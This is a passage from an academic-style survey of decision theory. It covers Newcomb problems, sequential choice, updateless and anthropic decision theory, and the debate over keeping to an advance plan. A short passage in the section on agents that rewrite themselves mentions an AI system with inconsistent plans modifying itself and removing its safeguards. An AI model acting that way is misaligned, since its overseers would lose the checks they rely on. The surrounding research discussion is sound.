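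The commenter thought that everyone might agree on this, but drew a consequence that dadadarren didn't discuss. A machine can have a procedure that does well in each individual situation and still do badly in a succession of them, or in situations where others can analyse it. Whoever builds the machine has to specify what it should optimise over, which may include a great many moments.

This is a serious difficulty for the defence. If each decision belongs to one moment's standpoint, no standpoint is left from which to weigh the moments against one another. A designer who follows CDT does have an answer, but it is lopsided because she counts only what her redesign will cause. She builds an agent that takes one box if the predictor examines it after the redesign and both boxes if the predictor examined it earlier. Someone who wanted the agent to do well over its whole life would have no reason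 to make its choice depend on the date of the redesign.

### A bet on the predictor

In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) concludes that a sequence of choices can lead a follower of CDT into a guaranteed loss. Once the agent has acted, what her act indicates about things it didn't cause becomes relevant to her next decision, even under CDT. Ahmed blames the idea that agents see the acts they are contemplating from a special standpoint that makes evidence any observer could use irrelevant or invisible to them.

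In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Wolfgang Schwarz mentions a stronger version of that idea, on which someone who is deliberating shouldn't treat her possible acts as evidence about the past. If that were right, EDT would lose its reason to take one box. It wouldn't answer Ahmed's point, though, because she is no longer deliberating about an act she has already performed.

The Newcomb Insurance case in Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* shows how the conflict works. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take it alone. After choosing, but before anyone opens the box, she must bet on whether he predicted her choice correctly. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Adding the box and the bet together gives these totals.

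| What she does | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, bets he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Takes one box, bets he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Takes both, bets he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Takes both, bets he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor's accuracy is *R*, betting that he was right has an expected value of 25*R* − 75(1 − *R*) = 100*R* − 75 dollars, which is positive whenever *R* is above 75%. In that case, she knows at the first stage that she will make this bet, so only the first and third rows remain. Under CDT she should then take one box if she thinks it more likely than not that he expected her to take one, and both boxes otherwise.

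Either way, another row would have paid her $50 more whatever the prediction was. Taking both boxes and betting against the predictor beats taking one and betting on him, and taking one and betting against him beats taking both and betting on him. A follower of CDT who could choose a whole plan at the start would therefore reject every plan that includes a bet on him. But when the time comes to bet, she bets on him, even though all she has learned about the world in between is what she herself did.

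In this case she misses out on $50 but need not end up poorer than she began. EDT also recommends taking one box and betting on the predictor, so someone who follows it misses out on the same $50. As Neal explains, Ahmed accepts this. He is challenging the familiar argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that anyone who takes one could have done better. If the same objection applies to CDT's own advice, CDT's defenders can't use it against EDT.

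### Control over one choice at a time

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz replies that "you could have done better" is a good objection to a single choice, because an agent should make the most of the situation she is in. It is a bad objection to a sequence of choices, because at each stage she controls only what she does then, and she should treat her later acts like those of another person. Similarly, two people who betray each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma have made no mistake, because neither could have brought about mutual cooperation alone.

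The same goes for her apparent regret. After taking one box, she may think that she should have taken both, so that she could now bet against the predictor and collect $175. But if she had taken both, she would still have bet on him and ended up with $25. Schwarz also denies that her preference reverses. At both stages she prefers the combination of taking both boxes and betting against the predictor, but she was never in a position to choose it.

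This is close to dadadarren's distinction between a personal strategy and a coordination strategy, with the agent's successive selves in place of the twenty players. Schwarz admits that his reply leaves something unexplained. The agent's desires don't change, she receives no news, and she could make the second choice immediately after the first. If she made both simultaneously, CDT would treat them as a single choice among four rows and reject the row it recommends when she makes them in sequence.

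He sharpens the mismatch in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* by letting her toss a fair coin at the first stage. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land. If she could choose a whole plan, the only one she could settle on without wanting to change it would be to toss the coin and bet against the predictor. The opaque box then has an even chance of holding $100, and the plan is worth an average of $75. If she faces the choices one at a time and follows the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, which selects the best of the stable options, she takes one box, bets on the predictor and collects $125.

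So the only plan she could rationally choose is one she would not carry out, and she does better by not carrying it out. In Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent would pay for the power to bind herself. Here Schwarz advises her not to use that power, because it changes what the predictor will expect of her and so makes the box more likely to be empty. It therefore doesn't follow that an agent who falls short of her best plan always needs more control over her future acts.

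### Losses that remain

Schwarz proves that, outside a class of situations he calls bizarre, a more permissive version of CDT, which allows any stable option and not only the best, avoids the problem with the coin. In the comments, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow offered a harder case for the defence. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor has put nothing in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the box after it, and a bill for $100 in the box before it. She is certain that his prediction is correct.

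Suppose she is holding A. If he expected her to keep it, A is empty and B holds $100. If he expected her to exchange it, A holds the bill for $100 and B is empty. B is worth $100 more than A in both cases, so under CDT she should pay the $60 to exchange. But he foresaw the exchange, so B is empty and she has lost $60. The same thing happens whichever box she starts with, and keeping her first box would have cost her nothing. At the outset, CDT rules out every plan that includes an exchange, because she could take the second box from the start and save the fee.

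Schwarz answered that she should keep her box if the predictor can't foresee how her indecision between the boxes will end. He agreed that she has to pay if the predictor can foresee this, and he called that case worrying. He also noticed an oddity that arises if she picks her first box at random. He thinks she should keep it if she doesn't know which one she got, but exchange it if she looks, whatever she finds. She can foresee this, so she has a reason not to look. In the urn game, by contrast, only a green ball reverses the judgement.

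In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz discusses a simpler trap devised by Oesterheld and Conitzer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. A predictor has put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. At least one box must be full, so one of them has at least an even chance of holding $3, and by CDT, buying that box has an expected profit of at least 50 cents. But if three in four buyers pick the box the predictor expected, buyers lose 25 cents on average. An agent who knows that she will buy should pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid seeing the offer, although she could decline it for free.

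Neal suspects that some of these cases cannot arise. In Newcomb Insurance, for example, someone who wants the best whole plan leans towards taking both boxes and betting against the predictor if she thinks he expected her to take one. Because she leans that way, she comes to think he expected her to take both, so she now prefers one box, and the cycle starts again. She eventually stops for an effectively random reason. She stops leaning either way only when she thinks both predictions equally likely, and a random choice matches the prediction half the time. But the case requires a predictor who is right more than 75% of the time, so Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could make it possible.

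That objection is strong against the planner's version of the case but weaker against Schwarz's, in which the agent takes the stages in order and reaches a stable answer that a predictor might well foresee. It also doesn't obviously apply to Gallow's exchange, where paying the fee looks $40 better whatever the agent believes.

CDT is not the only theory that leads to sure losses. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and adds that for almost any two theories one can find cases that favour either. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions that make these theories look inconsistent over time, every theory satisfying two attractive postulates has a similar problem. So although Ahmed's cases show that the special standpoint has a disadvantage, they don't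 establish that giving it up would have none.

### Perhaps she is the prediction

Cooper and colleagues keep CDT and change what the agent believes about where she is. If the predictor works by simulating her, she may be the simulation, and in that case her choice does affect what goes into the box. Suppose she gives this a probability of 1/2. As the simulation, she adds $1,000,000 by taking one box. As the real person, she gives up $1,000. One box is therefore better by

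½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends it. The idea is about twenty years old, and Neal was among the first to propose it. His 2026 paper arrives at the same figure. It is half the $999,000 that separates the two plans in advance, because the agent makes the choice twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the boxes.

The argument needs the simulated agent to care how much money the real one receives. If she doesn't, Neal observes, she should choose as if she were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. He finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can't tell which of the two she is. On Gao's theory, the argument fails at the start because no probability can be assigned to which one she is. Dadadarren must therefore reject an argument for taking one box under CDT that relies only on the agent's uncertainty about her own position.

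Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor who is 75% accurate. Before the experiment, the expected value of taking one box is $750,000, and that of taking both is $251,000. They model the predictor as tossing a coin. On tails, he simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. On heads, he fills it or leaves it empty at random. The agent therefore chooses once after heads and twice after tails, just as Sleeping Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. If she divides her probability equally between heads and tails, she has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, and if she follows SIA, she has a 1/3 chance.

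With these stakes CDT favours one box on either belief, by $249,250 or by about $332,667. Smaller stakes separate them. Suppose the opaque box holds $2,500 when full. In advance, one box is worth 0.75 × 2,500 = $1,875 and two are worth $1,625. With a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, the agent values one box at about $167 more than two and keeps to the plan. With a 1/4 chance, she values it at

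¼ × 2,500 − ¾ × 1,000 = −$125

relative to two, and abandons the plan, as the driver did with a similar belief.

The agent needn't assume that she and her simulations always act as one. Neal imagines a predictor who runs three simulations and follows the majority. If each copy makes its own random choice, the best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%. Occasionally taking the second box adds a little money, and a single simulation that does so doesn't change the majority. The plan earns only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but it is stable for every copy, like the random rule in the reversed urn game.

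It is less certain that any of this helps with actual predictors. The driver in the desert studies a face and Neal's restaurant owner consults a list of orders, and neither creates anyone who could wonder whether she was real. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might still identify with a prediction if it is sure to match what she does, on the ground that only behaviour or function should determine who she might be. Neal ties the argument to conscious simulations and advises taking both boxes if the predictor merely sorts people into categories. If the hitchhiker may be the driver's picture of her in town, paying could be what gets her rescued; otherwise, refusing to pay simply saves her $100.

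### How far a change of belief can go

Cooper and colleagues ask how generally this repair works. They describe each part of the world that depends on the agent by a function *F*, which gives its behaviour for every policy she might adopt. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Theodora has to choose twice, with no memory of the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

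*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Theodora would behave exactly this way if she simulated Dorothea three times and then, with probability 5/6, did what the majority of the simulations did, and otherwise did the opposite. Two occasions with three simulations each make six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. By the rule that counts copies, Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being one of her sister's simulations. CDT can then support the best policy, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time.

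An exact model of this kind exists when *F* is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that can be written with no negative coefficients. If *F* is merely continuous, a sequence of simulation models can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some sequence of policies that CDT supports in those models approaches the best policies. If *F* is also differentiable everywhere, no approximation is needed. The agent then weights each part of the world by how strongly it responds to small changes in her policy, and CDT with these beliefs always permits the best policy. All three methods assume that separate acts are random and independent once everyone's policy is fixed, and the paper shows that this assumption is necessary.

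As with the driver and with Taylor's theorem about forgetful agents, CDT permits the best policy but does not require it. Dorothea's best policy is worth 2.19. CDT also permits her to always defect, which is worth 2.08, or to cooperate about 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy of all.

The beliefs are also not unique. In a second version of the example, medication sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random, and *F* involves a square root. One of the methods gives her a 1/3 chance of being herself and another gives her 1/6, and both support the best policy, which is always to cooperate. Infinitely many other assignments would also support it, so it is hard to regard any of them as her opinion about where she is. Like the shares of responsibility in the urn game, these numbers depend on an analysis of the whole policy.

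If *F* jumps, the repair can fail altogether. Suppose a predictor detects the probability with which the agent will take one box, and fills the opaque box if it is at least 1/2. The agent's best policy is to take one box with probability exactly 1/2, which secures the million and adds the $1,000 half the time, for an expected $1,000,500. She will be willing to randomise only if both acts look equally good to her. Her chance of being the real agent, multiplied by $1,000, must therefore equal what she expects to gain by taking one box as part of the prediction. If the transparent box holds $2,000 instead, the best policy is still 1/2, but the same belief no longer makes the two acts look equally good, and her belief about whether she is the real agent or part of the prediction shouldn't depend on how much money is in a box.

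Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that there is a single problem in which no reasonable belief of this kind makes the best policy acceptable to CDT. A reasonable belief must meet two conditions. If the world contains an exact copy of the agent, she must give some probability to being that copy and suppose that her act makes the copy more likely to act the same way. She must also give zero probability to being in a situation that cannot occur under her policy. In that problem, an agent who meets both conditions and follows CDT will depart from the only policy that was best beforehand.

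## Must a rational agent keep to the plan it would have made beforehand?

In the last problem that Cooper and colleagues describe, a follower of CDT will depart from her best plan whatever she reasonably believes about who she is. This counts against CDT only if she ought to keep to that plan. Neal, Ape in the coat and dadadarren try to explain why a green-ball holder who reasons well has not really reversed her judgement. Other writers accept that reversals happen but disagree about whether they are mistakes.

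### An agent that would rewrite itself

Yudkowsky thinks they are mistakes because of what an agent would do if it could change its own program. Before going to sleep, the agent wants to refuse the bet, but it foresees that if it updates on waking in a green room, it will accept. Judged by its current decision method, it is better off changing itself so that it will refuse, so it does. An agent that cared only about paperclips would make the same change. A decision method that leads an agent to abandon it is reflectively inconsistent, and Yudkowsky finds this kind of objection compelling.

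The argument shows that the agent has a reason to change, but a person can have a good reason to become irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story of Parfit's in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug was sensible, but what he says under its influence is still irrational. Yudkowsky's case is stronger, because the drug helps only through the robber's reaction to the man's state of mind. In the urn game nobody inspects the players' minds, and the change improves the outcome through the answers they give.

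The argument also matters in practice. According to LessWrong's entry on UDT, an AI system with inconsistent plans has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. A safeguard is of little use if the system is motivated to remove it. Demski's *Understanding Trust* uses several versions of UDT to study which properties of an agent would persist through self-modification.

Yudkowsky worried that if an agent shouldn't update on finding itself in a green room, it perhaps shouldn't treat any fact about its place among observers as evidence. In a vast enough universe, particles will occasionally collide to form a "Boltzmann brain", which has somebody's experiences and false memories for a moment and then falls apart. Such brains might greatly outnumber ordinary people. Most of them would experience noise, so an agent that experiences an orderly world would normally count this as evidence that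 it isn't one of them. But if the agent may use only the fact that someone has such an experience, it loses this evidence, because a universe full of random brains also contains some with orderly experiences. Yudkowsky asked whether any form of inference could reject the Boltzmann brain conclusion without relying on subjectivity.

One commenter answered that a UDT agent needn't decide which kind of brain it is. It can regard itself as both kinds and notice that it can do nearly all its good through the ordinary ones. A commenter on *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* gave the example of going to the gym when there are ten random brains for every real person. Exercise is useless to the brains, but a rule of ignoring them benefits the real person. Dadadarren agreed about the gym but didn't adopt the rule. He thinks "I am a Boltzmann brain" has no probability,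 and that a brain about to vanish has nothing at stake, so an agent may as well decide as if it were not such a brain. Both answers address what to do, but neither gives anyone a reason to trust her memories of having studied physics, which was the original worry.

### Choosing the policy before the evidence

Wei Dai described the idea that became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code and a record of everything it has sensed and remembered, and must choose an output. In the version McAllister presents in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the agent compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs before it receives any input.

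1. The player lists the mappings. Only a green ball calls for an answer, so without randomising she has two: yes on green, or no on green.
2. For each mapping, she works out what would happen with each urn if that mapping were in use. If all twenty players run the same procedure, yes brings +$12 with the mostly green urn and −$52 with the mostly red one. No brings nothing.
3. She weights these results by the probabilities she held at the start, ½ and ½, and gets −$20 for yes and zero for no. She selects no.
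4. She draws a ball. If it is green, she looks up the answer for green and says no.

The ball determines which line of the table she reads, but she doesn't use it to change the table. *Another attempt to explain UDT* applies the same idea to Sleeping Beauty. It says "You're all your copies at once," so she can act as if it were both Monday and Tuesday until she learns which it is.

The second step, where the player says what depends on her mapping, largely determines what UDT recommends. If the other nineteen are sure to say yes on green whatever she does, her mapping controls only her own answer, and UDT recommends saying yes, for the reason Neal gave in the charity example. UDT therefore doesn't always recommend refusing the bet. It removes the reversal in both cases, but she still needs to know how far the other players' answers depend on the same reasoning as hers.

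Dai proposed choosing the whole mapping at once as a repair to his first version, and this also helps when players should do different things. In Neal's reversed game, a mapping that includes names can assign "no" if Alice draws green and "yes" if anyone else does, which is the plan worth $22.80.

UDT asks more of people in a case called counterfactual mugging, which *Timeline of decision theory* says Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided he expects that you would have paid on tails. Beforehand, a policy of paying is worth

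½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950.

The coin lands tails and he asks for the money. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, though before the toss both would have recommended committing to pay. UDT recommends paying.

Once the agent has learned the outcome, "you will be richer" is no longer a reason to keep to the plan. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually get the million. But in counterfactual mugging, the person who pays on tails knows that she gets nothing for it and that the heads result which justified the policy did not occur. A green-ball holder who follows UDT is in a similar position. By her updated probability, she forgoes an expected gain of $5.60 for the group, and the losses her policy avoids are mainly in games where she draws red.

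### Linked decisions

Armstrong wants to settle such choices without asking how likely an agent is to be one observer or another. In his anthropic decision theory (ADT), an agent looks for links between her decision and those of others. A link restricts which combinations of decisions can occur, such as "we will both answer alike". It is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to decide in a way that makes it true. An ADT agent accepts self-confirming links with anyone who would also accept them, then chooses what is best given those links, using the probabilities an outsider would assign.

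The best choice depends on how the agents feel about one another. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy, for *x* pounds, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She is offered one coupon after heads and two after tails. Her decisions at the different wakings are linked, so she buys every time or never.

If she adds up the welfare of all her wakings, buying is worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2,

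and she will pay up to 67p. If she cares only about the Beauty who is awake now, the second coupon on tails does nothing for her. Buying is then worth

½ × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*,

and she will pay no more than 50p. The first price is what we would expect from someone who used SIA, and the second from someone who used SSA, but Armstrong gets both from the same fair coin.

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Armstrong imagines a version in which the experimenter creates two people, Beauty and Snow White, after tails, but only one of them after heads. A selfish Beauty might identify with whoever exists after heads, or she might care about that outcome only if the person is physically her.

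| Whose welfare counts | Value after heads | Value after tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, added up | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | 67p |
| Everyone's, averaged | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 50p |
| Her own, identifying with whoever exists after heads | −*x* | 1 − *x* | 50p |
| Her own, as one physical person | −*x*/2 on average | 1 − *x* | 67p |

The average also depends on whom she includes. If she also includes a large population of other people, her price rises back towards 67p. The same effect appears in the urn game with separate bets, where each green-ball holder wins $1 or loses $3. The policy of accepting is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −$1 when averaged over the people who bet, but +30 cents when averaged over all twenty players.

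Armstrong uses this to make the doomsday argument less alarming. Suppose an event with probability ½ would save humanity and bring the total number of humans to 200 trillion instead of 200 billion. An agent who cares about average welfare can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if this event happens and one that pays £1 if an unrelated event with the same probability happens. By Armstrong's formula, she values the second about 500 times as highly. This is because a pound raises the average more when there are fewer people, not because she expects extinction.

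ADT leaves this question open, because Armstrong assumes consistency over time. His first principle is that an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her later self will have forgotten it or will have different preferences. He supports it by pointing out that traders can exploit people whose preferences change predictably. The refusal in the urn game depends on this principle. A green ball drawn by an ordinary person is ordinary evidence, so a player could use a probability of 0.9, accept that the answers of all the green-ball holders are linked, and calculate an expected gain of $5.60. They would then all say yes, so their answers would match as she assumed. She would refuse only if she evaluated the linked answers from before the draw.

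Armstrong uses a second principle, that how a decision problem came about doesn't matter, to extend the result to people who had no earlier time at which to plan. Copies that a machine has just created should choose as they would if they were copies of an earlier Beauty. He asks whether Beauty, on waking, would pay to have her memories of Sunday restored while she decides. It seems she wouldn't, since they would tell her nothing relevant to the choice.

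### Letting the reversal stand

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, defends the combination that causes the most trouble. Beauty uses SIA to form her beliefs and EDT to act on them. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails, which is worth +$1.50. At each waking she can take one that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. She gives heads a probability of 1/3, and she expects to do the same thing at both wakings, so she values it at

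1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 2 × 6 = +$1.67.

If she takes every bet she is offered, she loses $2 whichever way the coin lands.

DiGiovanni's answer depends on whether Beauty can bind herself on Sunday. If she can, she will commit to taking only the first bet, which avoids a sure loss. If she can't, she makes a fresh decision on waking, when she thinks tails likely enough to make the second bet attractive whether or not she took the first. Taking both bets guarantees a loss, but she never decides on both at once.

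An obvious objection is that a belief the agent binds herself not to act on is hardly a belief. DiGiovanni replies that she uses it whenever she really has a choice, and that acts ruled out by a commitment are no longer among her options. He has no refutation for someone who holds as a basic principle that an agent should do whatever was best in advance, but he sees no reason to give weight to a coin result that didn't occur.

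He also objects to choosing beliefs for the sake of consistency. Such reversals appear with EDT but not with CDT, and only if the agent cares about the others in her position. To avoid them, Beauty would have to adjust her probability for heads according to how convinced she was by EDT and how much she cared about her other selves. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observes that conflicts between the best advance policy and later behaviour are common in problems that don't involve self-location. Carlsmith does not find it attractive to "believe whatever you have to in order to do the right thing". He suggests that people who dislike these conflicts change how they choose, by adopting an updateless theory, rather than change their view of what the evidence shows.

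Nor does refusing to update always prevent a reversal. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, ten people are in a room, and a coin decides whether one of them at random gets a red jacket (heads) or all ten do (tails). Suppose each person in a jacket can take a bet that wins her $5 on heads and costs her $1 on tails, and cares only about her own money. Beforehand, accepting is worth

½ × 1/10 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −25 cents.

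A wearer who keeps her probability for heads at ½ values the bet at +$2 and accepts it. If she updates, her probability for heads falls to 1/11 and she refuses, as she would have planned.

Tailoring beliefs to the best plan can also achieve very little. Cooper and colleagues consider a general class of rules for assigning beliefs about who one is. For any rule in this class, they construct problems in which the other agents copy the chooser almost exactly and some policies do better than others. CDT with the beliefs the rule assigns still accepts every policy that gives each act a positive probability.

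One commenter objected that SIA and EDT together count Beauty's second waking twice, and compared DiGiovanni to a painter who has two recipes for purple, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after, and who follows both and so adds red twice. DiGiovanni replied that SIA and EDT aren't alternatives, because SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do. He added that he never aimed to match the best advance plan. The objection assumes that aim, so it can't be a reason for him to adopt it.

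Another commenter argued that most agents who can rewrite themselves will do so, so almost everyone in the universe will eventually descend from agents who stopped updating in this way. The commenter thought it would be odd if the correct method were one that almost nobody used. DiGiovanni did not find this odd, because those agents' predecessors bound them not to update and nobody has bound him.

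DiGiovanni's position has an uncomfortable result in the urn game. The players meet beforehand, but they only talk, and in *Against dynamic consistency* he insists that intending to do something later doesn't bind one's later self to do it. A green-ball holder who follows EDT and is confident that the others think as she does will therefore say yes. If all the players are like her, the group loses an average of $20 a game. Before the draw, each player would pay up to a dollar for a device that held them to their agreement. DiGiovanni can recommend the device, but if the players don't have it, he can't call any of them irrational.

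### One person or a series of persons

His view draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's account of a person as a series of stages. Hedden holds in *Time-slice rationality* that, when we judge rationality, two stages of one person are related in much the same way as stages of two different people. In his earlier thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), he rejects arguments that infer what a person should believe or prefer from how rational people would behave over time. If today's self and tomorrow's are separate deciders, a sure loss across two days resembles the loss two people bring on themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

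Carlsmith argues for consistency using Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, the hitchhiker would agree to wear a bomb that would blow off her arm if she failed to pay the driver in town, so she might as well skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a story about the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the hitchhiker does. The mother meets them in town, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that the mother burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because her daughter is already safe. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker, once in town, is in the same position as her mother.

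The comparison works only if the stages of a life are that separate. The mother made no promise, whereas the hitchhiker is the person whose future conduct the driver was judging. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating UDT's advice as a kind of cooperation with one's past self, a consideration from outside decision theory. This makes paying look less strange, but if someone feels she owes her past self no cooperation, it gives her no reason to pay.

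Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar case, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin that will make you ill for a day. You would drink it tomorrow afternoon, after the money has arrived. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen think a rational person can form the plan and then carry it out, because rationality means following the way of deliberating that serves her best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a 2025 revision, reports wide agreement that Quinn's self-torturer should resist turning up the dial one more step, but no such agreement about drinking the toxin.

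The green-ball holder doesn't fit neatly with either. Like the self-torturer, she and her companions will do badly if each acts on her preference at the time. But she has less reason to look back with relief than a self-torturer who stops in time, because when the players keep their agreement, nine in ten of the green balls a player draws will come from games in which the group would have won $12.

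### Does doing better make a choice rational?

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, thinks the mistake is to give the present moment special authority. Defenders of CDT often say that Newcomb's predictor punishes people for being rational, or for lacking the power to bind themselves. Greene replies that the predictor responds only to what people will do. The driver in Parfit's story leaves behind anyone who won't pay, whether their reasons are good or bad. The power to bind themselves would save them, but so would enough charm to persuade him, and nobody says he punishes people for lacking charm.

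McClennen's remedy is to keep the resolutions one has actually made, which doesn't help an agent who first hears about the prediction after it has happened. Greene proposes that she should follow the plan that would have had the highest expected value at the beginning, whether or not she thought of it then. He first takes this to be the beginning of her life, but then prefers the beginning of everything, since it would be arbitrary to treat a prediction made just before her birth differently from one made just after. She can still use what she has learned about the problem, so if she finds out in town that the driver was guessing, she may keep her money.

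Choosing the plan that looked best at an earlier time can give the wrong answer if that time isn't early enough. Greene describes an agent who will be offered $1,000. One psychologist gives her $1 billion if he predicts that she will accept it. Later, a second psychologist gives her $1 million if he predicts that she will turn it down. Each is right 90% of the time. Between the two predictions, the best plan is to turn the money down. Before both predictions, the best plan is to accept it, which is worth about $900 million, compared with about $101 million for turning it down.

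Evaluating a plan at an earlier time does not by itself determine what a player should do in the urn game. Greene judges plans by their causal effects, and a player's own plan affects only her own answer, however early she adopts it. She is certain to choose refusal, whatever she expects the others to do, only if she evaluates a plan for all twenty players.

Schwarz rejects the underlying standard in *On Functional Decision Theory*. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a person who sees a million dollars in one of them gains another $1,000 by taking both. People who take one box usually end up richer because they usually find a full box in front of them. In Schwarz's view, this doesn't show that they choose well once they see the boxes. Greene would answer that a theory of rationality should help to explain why some people succeed and others with equally accurate beliefs don't. He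 also predicts that, given time and enough variety in their circumstances, people will drift towards the more successful rules. That may be true, but Schwarz can accept it and still say that people who follow those rules sometimes give up $1,000 for nothing.

### Which beliefs count as the earlier ones?

An agent who follows the plan she would have made beforehand needs to specify when "beforehand" was. Greene criticises a theory of Christopher Meacham's on this point. On one reading of the theory, the agent follows the policy that was best by the beliefs she would have had without any evidence. Without evidence, she doesn't know the date, so she can't tell whether the prediction has already happened. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, a policy of paying brings her only half the reward in expectation. She would therefore refuse to pay $600,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000,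 and drivers who reliably predict this would leave her in the desert.

In a second approach, the agent's commitments depend on when it gives up updating. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes an agent that begins with some ordinary theory X and, at the first opportunity, commits itself to whatever policy X then recommends. The result is called "Son of X". Suppose every player follows EDT and expects the others to give the same answer. If they give up updating before the draw, they commit to refusing, but a green-ball holder who does so after looking at her ball commits to accepting.

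DiGiovanni agrees that a person who becomes updateless should use the beliefs she has at the time. A commenter asked why she should not go back to even earlier beliefs. Suppose she resolves now that if she ever becomes updateless, she will use today's beliefs. When she does, she could reflect that at fifteen she would have made the same resolution about her beliefs at fifteen, if she had known how. She could treat her failure to do so as a historical accident and correct it by using those earlier beliefs. DiGiovanni answered that acting on today's beliefs would be a mistake only from the standpoint of her younger self, which she no longer holds.

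The problem is worse for mathematical facts. Yudkowsky's experimenter uses a digit of pi in place of a coin. The digit could never have been different, and the subject assigned even odds only because they hadn't worked it out. An agent that follows a policy based on those odds gives up money for the sake of a mathematically impossible outcome. To choose its policy from the earliest standpoint, an agent would have to imagine itself knowing hardly any mathematics, and DiGiovanni doubts that any such self ever existed to make a commitment.

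Early beliefs can also be bad. Two agents, for example, can split $100 if their demands total no more than that, and otherwise get nothing. Each started out believing that others usually give in to a firm demand, and that adjusting to what it learns about an opponent invites exploitation. Each therefore adopted a policy of demanding $70 whatever it learns. When they meet, they understand each other perfectly but still follow their policies, so their demands total $140 and they get nothing.

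Yudkowsky has objected to portraying updateless agents as afraid of information. In his account, such an agent learns as much as anyone and responds in the way its past self would have wanted. This is right about most learning. If the players started out 90% sure that the coin favoured the mostly green urn, under UDT they would accept the bet at first, but their policy could include stopping after they had watched enough games go badly. The two bargainers, however, had to use their early beliefs to decide, before they met, which discoveries they could safely respond to. Agents who start with different beliefs will decide differently, and critics of updatelessness say they have seen no convincing argument that even very intelligent agents would start with compatible beliefs.

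These difficulties mostly don't arise in the urn game, because the players agree about the earlier beliefs and meet before anyone draws. The case for keeping to the plan is therefore unusually strong there, and weaker for a newly created copy who never had a chance to plan.

### Two answers that needn't compete

Like DiGiovanni, Dadadarren keeps the updated probability of 0.9 and won't change a belief to fit a policy. He also keeps the group's plan to refuse, as Yudkowsky and Dai do. He can do both because he thinks the probability and the plan answer different questions, so he doesn't need to say whether reversing the plan would be a fault.

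On dadadarren's view, Yudkowsky's self-modifying agent can see in advance that refusing is the best rule for all the copies, and that a copy choosing only for itself may have reason to accept. If the agent binds the copies to the rule, it chooses coordination over separate decisions, which doesn't show that 0.9 was the wrong probability. DiGiovanni could accept that description, except that he lets an EDT agent who has updated still treat her own answer as evidence of everyone's. Dadadarren thinks this step is the confusion. Armstrong also links the agents' answers, but he evaluates them with an outsider's probabilities, which is close to what dadadarren calls a coordination strategy.

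In a footnote to his post on the urn game, dadadarren says that his approach allows different best strategies from different perspectives, and he offers this as a possible though "not very satisfying" solution to Newcomb's problem. It is unsatisfying because it doesn't choose between the strategies. Yudkowsky, Dai and Greene tell a green-ball holder to act on a plan made from an earlier standpoint, and DiGiovanni tells her to act on what she now believes unless something really binds her. Dadadarren tells her only what follows if she is coordinating and what follows if she isn't.
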